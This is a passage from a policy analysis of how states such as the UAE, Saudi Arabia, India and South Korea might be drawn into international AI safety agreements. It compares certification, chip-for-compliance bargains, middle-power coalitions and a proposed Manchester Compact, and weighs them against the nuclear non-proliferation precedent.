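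A capability threshold would matter most in the new programme. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the National Assembly that one of the programme's purposes was to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model good enough to do that would also be useful to attackers, so the ministry may want to publish the contest's models and keep the frontier model on its own servers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University has urged the government to define the programme's goals clearly before it starts. The rules for publishing weights belong in the document that sets out those goals, because the companies will accept conditions more readily before March than after they have a model to show.

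## What terms would bring them into a stronger agreement?

A government that makes its developers test a model before publishing it puts them at a disadvantage, because rivals abroad can release theirs without the delay. An international agreement could hold every member to the same rule. But the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea would each want something in return for signing, and most proposals offer them access to chips, models or markets. Whether that is enough depends on how much they trust the supplier and what they can get without signing.

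### When does joining pay?

A state gains by joining if

V × p − C > A

where V is the value of the access on offer, p is the chance that the suppliers keep their promise, C is the cost of complying, and A is the value of the best alternative outside.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the access is worth 100, the chance of getting it is 0.9, and the burden of compliance is 20. Joining is then worth 100 × 0.9 − 20 = 70. If the best alternative is worth 40, the state joins. Suppose the supplier then cuts off its foreign customers for a few weeks, and the state lowers its estimate of the chance of access to 0.6. Joining is now worth 100 × 0.6 − 20 = 40, the same as the alternative, so the state is indifferent. If better open-weight models then raise the value of the alternative to 55, the state stays out.

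The June 2026 cut-off must have lowered many governments' estimates of p. Winter-Levy points out that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries.

The condition assumes that a state gets nothing if the supplier breaks its promise. A state that keeps its alternative ready can fall back on it, and the condition becomes

p × (V − A) > C

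With p at 0.6 and the alternative at 55, V − A (roughly Winter-Levy's frontier premium) is 45. p(V − A) is then 0.6 × 45 = 27, which is more than the cost of 20, so the state joins after all. An unreliable supplier can therefore still attract members if the agreement lets them keep using other models, including Chinese ones. An agreement that banned those models would have to offer much more.

Governments also care about things this calculation leaves out, such as status and American military protection. The UAE and India have both sought status by hosting summits. South Korea and the UAE both depend on American protection, and either might accept a bad AI agreement to please Washington or reject a good one to avoid annoying it.

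Fear of AI risk is harder to turn into a reason to sign. A state that worries about AI-designed viruses benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it signs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A treaty can provide some of this confidence by taking effect only after a certain number of states have ratified it.

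### The main designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that certifies countries whose regulation of AI meets a common standard. Certified countries would limit their trade with the rest. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies share the benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules, and withhold chips from those that don't. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) argues that middle powers should bind their own companies first. The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree in November 2027.

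| Design | Who offers what | Who verifies | What happens to a defector | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | Members offer their markets and perhaps chips | An international body checks national regulators, and inspects companies for states that ask | It loses certification, then trade | National licences could restrict it |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its allies offer chips, models and aid | International inspectors, other members, and powerful members' intelligence services | Expulsion, with no more frontier hardware or software | Members control the weights of high-risk models |
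| Benefit sharing for safety rules | Leading AI states offer resources, access or profits | Whoever verifies the safety rules | Suppliers stop, but it may keep what it has | Hosted access avoids handing over weights |
| Middle powers first | Members offer each other computing, research and custom | Members license and inspect the most powerful systems | A company could lose its licence; members would have to agree a penalty for states | Encouraged |
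| Manchester Compact | Britain offers its institute's expertise | Independent experts | No penalty announced | No rule announced |

### Certified countries

Trager and colleagues model their International AI Organization partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a grey list and a black list of countries with weak controls. The UAE came under this kind of pressure in 2022, when the task force put it on the grey list. The task force removed it in 2024, after the government had tightened its supervision of banks and other businesses, which no treaty forced it to do.

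To win certification, a country would have to license the development and deployment of large models, the companies that train them, and big data centres. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest covering models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model exceeds the suggested threshold, so the university would have had to tell a regulator about its data, hardware and training plans before training began. The thousand B200s that South Korea plans to lend its contest teams are right at the data-centre limit.

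Certification could also require a country to write the trade limits into its own law. Sanctions normally depend on one government choosing to punish another, and each would rather leave that to someone else. With the limits already in law, the penalty would apply unless governments acted together to lift it. However, a country with a large market might leave, and others might follow. The organisation also seems unlikely to withdraw certification from the United States or China.

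In most countries, domestic regulators would inspect developers, which protects the secrets of the leading ones. A small state could ask the international body to do it instead. This would suit the Gulf, where governments own the developers they would be checking. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, the former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared nuclear inspections to lift inspections. His point was that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less credible than one from an independent inspector.

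The design has two weak points for state-backed programmes. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by moving a project to the defence ministry. It also asks regulators to prevent forbidden kinds of fine-tuning and unauthorised copying of weights. No regulator can do that once a model is public, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would have had to stop MBZUAI from publishing K2 Horizon. Trade limits also work poorly on open weights. A certified country could make a bank show which model its chatbot uses, but it could hardly check what every hobbyist runs at home. If China stayed uncertified, the limits would also affect the many products built on Alibaba's Qwen.

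*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) concentrates on hardware, which is easier to control. Under its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a country without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Members would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later build checks into the chips themselves. The agreement would fill the main gap in the American chip terms, which have no published requirement to test models.

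Belfield's plan relies on frontier training continuing to need vast numbers of chips in a few visible places. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough or if developers could spread training across many sites. A country that had already bought its chips would then have little reason to stay in the agreement.

### Chips for Peace and shared benefits

Under Chips for Peace, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting either commitment. Most states could join if they accepted all three, but O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, which would exclude the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

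The rules would apply only to models with capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. They would probably not cover K2 Horizon or SK Telecom's A.X K2, so the developers of those models could keep publishing weights under national policy. Members might control the export of weights for models known to be very risky. Because putting weights online exports them to everyone, this would effectively ban the open release of those models.

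Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, write that leading states could share resources, access or profits. O'Keefe's more specific list includes subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, and cash. He wants the recipients to say what they would find attractive, because their needs differ. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds a joint research laboratory as another possible incentive. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that the earlier security agreements it examines often used clear benefits to persuade states to join or stay.

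O'Keefe worries that a recipient might take chips or weights, leave the agreement, and keep them. A supplier can guard against this by offering only what it can withdraw, such as access to a hosted model. That protection lowers p for the recipient in the sum and makes the offer less attractive, because the supplier can also withdraw access from a state that has kept its side of the agreement.

Chips delivered in yearly instalments are a possible compromise. The recipient keeps each delivery, so it can't lose everything at once, but it has to keep complying to get the next generation. O'Keefe also suggests procedures that make it harder for powerful members to act alone. For instance, the agreement could require a vote of the members, or at least several weeks' notice, before anyone suspended a country's access. The United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the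 June order shows how broad such an exception could be.

He also admits that the scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and members regulate them in good faith. Governments may be lenient with national champions, and the four states fund theirs. Reviews by other members and visits from outside inspectors would therefore matter more in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh than where the regulator has no stake in the developer.

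### Middle powers that bind themselves first

Tapscott accepts that middle powers can't make American or Chinese laboratories stop. He thinks they should agree on principles, apply them to their own companies and institutions, and then use their combined economic and diplomatic influence to seek wider agreements. They could also license and inspect the most powerful systems and require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and serious failures. He names Canada, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia as possible partners, which would also share computing and research.

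This plan requires much less trust in Washington than Chips for Peace does. It also offers less, since none of these countries has a frontier model to share. But members would not have to give up anything they already get from American or Chinese suppliers, so even a small benefit would justify the small burden of joining. For example, members could recognise each other's safety tests, so that a Korean developer could test a model once, in Seoul, and sell it in Canada without repeating the work.

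Britain has begun building such links. In October 2026 it agreed with Canada to work on compatible security standards and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). In November it agreed to explore similar cooperation with Norway, including sharing testing methods, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no rights or obligations. Of the four states, only South Korea is an obvious candidate for such a partnership now, because it has a testing institute. The UAE would first have to set one up. Its political system need not be an obstacle, since Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that both democracies and non-democracies signed the Call for Control, which proposed a new UN institution.

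Tapscott also wants members to support open models. That aim conflicts with inspection once an open model is among the most powerful. A coalition could resolve this by requiring a licence to publish such a model's weights.

A much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition restrict research as well as development. The coalition would start with transparency and confidence-building and work up to the full agreement. Checking researchers is more practical than it sounds, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. For the UAE, though, research limits would make MBZUAI less attractive to scientists, because the agreement would probably restrict work on new training methods.

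### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his plan on 30 November 2026. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

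The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea belong to the G20. The UAE does not, but it has attended several summits as a guest, and Britain could invite it. India may be the easiest to persuade. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian PM Seeks Global AI Pact at G20* reports that Narendra Modi asked for a global framework with transparency, human oversight and safeguards against misuse at the Johannesburg summit in 2025.

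On 2 September 2026 all three joined the rest of the G20 in adopting the Carolina Principles, an American text that takes a quite different approach. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes it as a non-binding call for sector-by-sector rules, with no new regulatory bodies for AI. Burnham could stay within that wording by relying on existing testing institutes, but a new inspection agency would be much harder to reconcile with it.

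The American president is a bigger obstacle than the principles. In September Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Burnham told The Economist that getting the United States and China to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging" (Hornung, *Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester*). Politico's account of the discussions quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing" (carried in Greek by enikos.gr, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*). Few people know what form the compact will take, and Britain is likely to begin private talks in Miami rather than make any substantive move there.

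For now, Britain's main offer is expertise. Its institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, according to the Associated Press, and Burnham has opened it to other countries. Its help would be useful to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and they would give up little by accepting it. But the institute still depends on American companies for access to their newest models, so Britain can more confidently promise help with testing Falcon or ALLaM than early warnings about American models.

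The compact will also need a rule on published weights. A strict reading of the first guardrail, that people can step in, would rule out open release altogether. South Korea, India and France would resist that. They would more easily accept a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Several of these designs borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Under the treaty, inspectors check only the declarations of the states without weapons.

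Those states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors compare these reports with what they find, and use seals and cameras between visits. If something is wrong, the agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the process is highly political, as Trager and colleagues point out.

The system failed in several ways. Iraq was a member of the treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then became more willing to use information from national intelligence services and adopted rules that gave inspectors wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. This is very close to the defection that O'Keefe fears with chips and weights.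 In 2008 supplier countries agreed to sell India civilian nuclear technology anyway. A government that expects a similar exemption for AI has a reason to hold out.

AI lacks some of the features that made nuclear inspection possible, such as a physical material to weigh and seal. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model also run hospital software. Inspecting a developer may reveal its methods, so leading states will be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. The nuclear powers also shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, and Trager and colleagues see no equally strong common interest in AI.

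AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. South Korea's memory makers are among the few suppliers at one of those steps, so the country could help enforce a chip agreement as well as be subject to it. American and Chinese specialists are also still willing to discuss verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that it can give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments.

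The UAE's nuclear history may be the most useful precedent. In 2009 it signed an agreement with the United States in which it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows both. In return it got access to American nuclear technology, and a South Korean consortium later built its reactors. The agreement also entitled it to terms no less favourable than those Washington gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia refused for years to make the same promise about enrichment. A rich state can therefore accept strict limits on a dangerous technology if it gets valuable supplies in return and a guarantee that its neighbours won't get better terms.

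### Does a two-tier bargain entrench the leaders?

The nuclear treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, which India has always called discriminatory. An AI agreement could create a similar divide by letting American and Chinese companies train ever stronger models while all other countries promised not to and became their customers. O'Keefe acknowledges complaints from developing countries that the IAEA's benefit programmes have fallen short of their aims. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that countries develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. Benefits that the leading AI countries can choose to grant may give them another means of influence over the recipients.

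Many countries have had little part in making the rules so far. According to a 2024 UN count cited in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN members took part in none of seven leading governance initiatives, and only seven states took part in all of them. The count predates the New Delhi Declaration and the Shanghai organisation. Participation has since widened, though mostly in texts that require little.

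Defenders of a bargain can reply that the two tiers already exist, and that second-tier status with written rights would be better than the position of allied governments at the June cut-off, when they had no written promise from Washington to invoke. This argument works for a state with no realistic prospect of a frontier model. It is less convincing for the UAE, which would give up the chance to train one on its new campus, a loss that should be counted as a drawback of compliance.

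Certification better addresses the suspicion that the rules would bind weaker states more tightly than stronger ones, because every member has to meet the same standard, including those with frontier developers. Trager and colleagues also suggest borrowing a feature of the IAEA's board, which reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. A country that caught up in AI would gain a seat, and other seats would go to states without frontier AI. These terms would not remove the suspicion, but the United States could reduce it by accepting tests of its own companies' models first.

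### Terms the four states might accept

The UAE wants a secure supply of chips more than anything else, and G42's licence exemption is due to expire in April 2027. The UAE would probably agree to test models before publishing their weights if Washington replaced that deadline with a longer commitment and promised not to offer a neighbour better terms. Saudi Arabia might agree to the same testing in exchange for faster, multi-year licences for Humain. Both could ask an international body or the British institute to do the testing, which would be cheaper than building their own capacity from nothing.

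India is likely to reject anything that resembles the nuclear treaty. The terms would have to apply equally to American companies, and India would want affordable computing power and the freedom to keep adapting open models. South Korea already has a testing institute and a law to build on. In June it lost access to Mythos 5 for defending its networks, so a guaranteed place among the trusted users of such models would be a strong offer. In return, South Korea could lower the compute threshold in its decree and help to track high-bandwidth memory.
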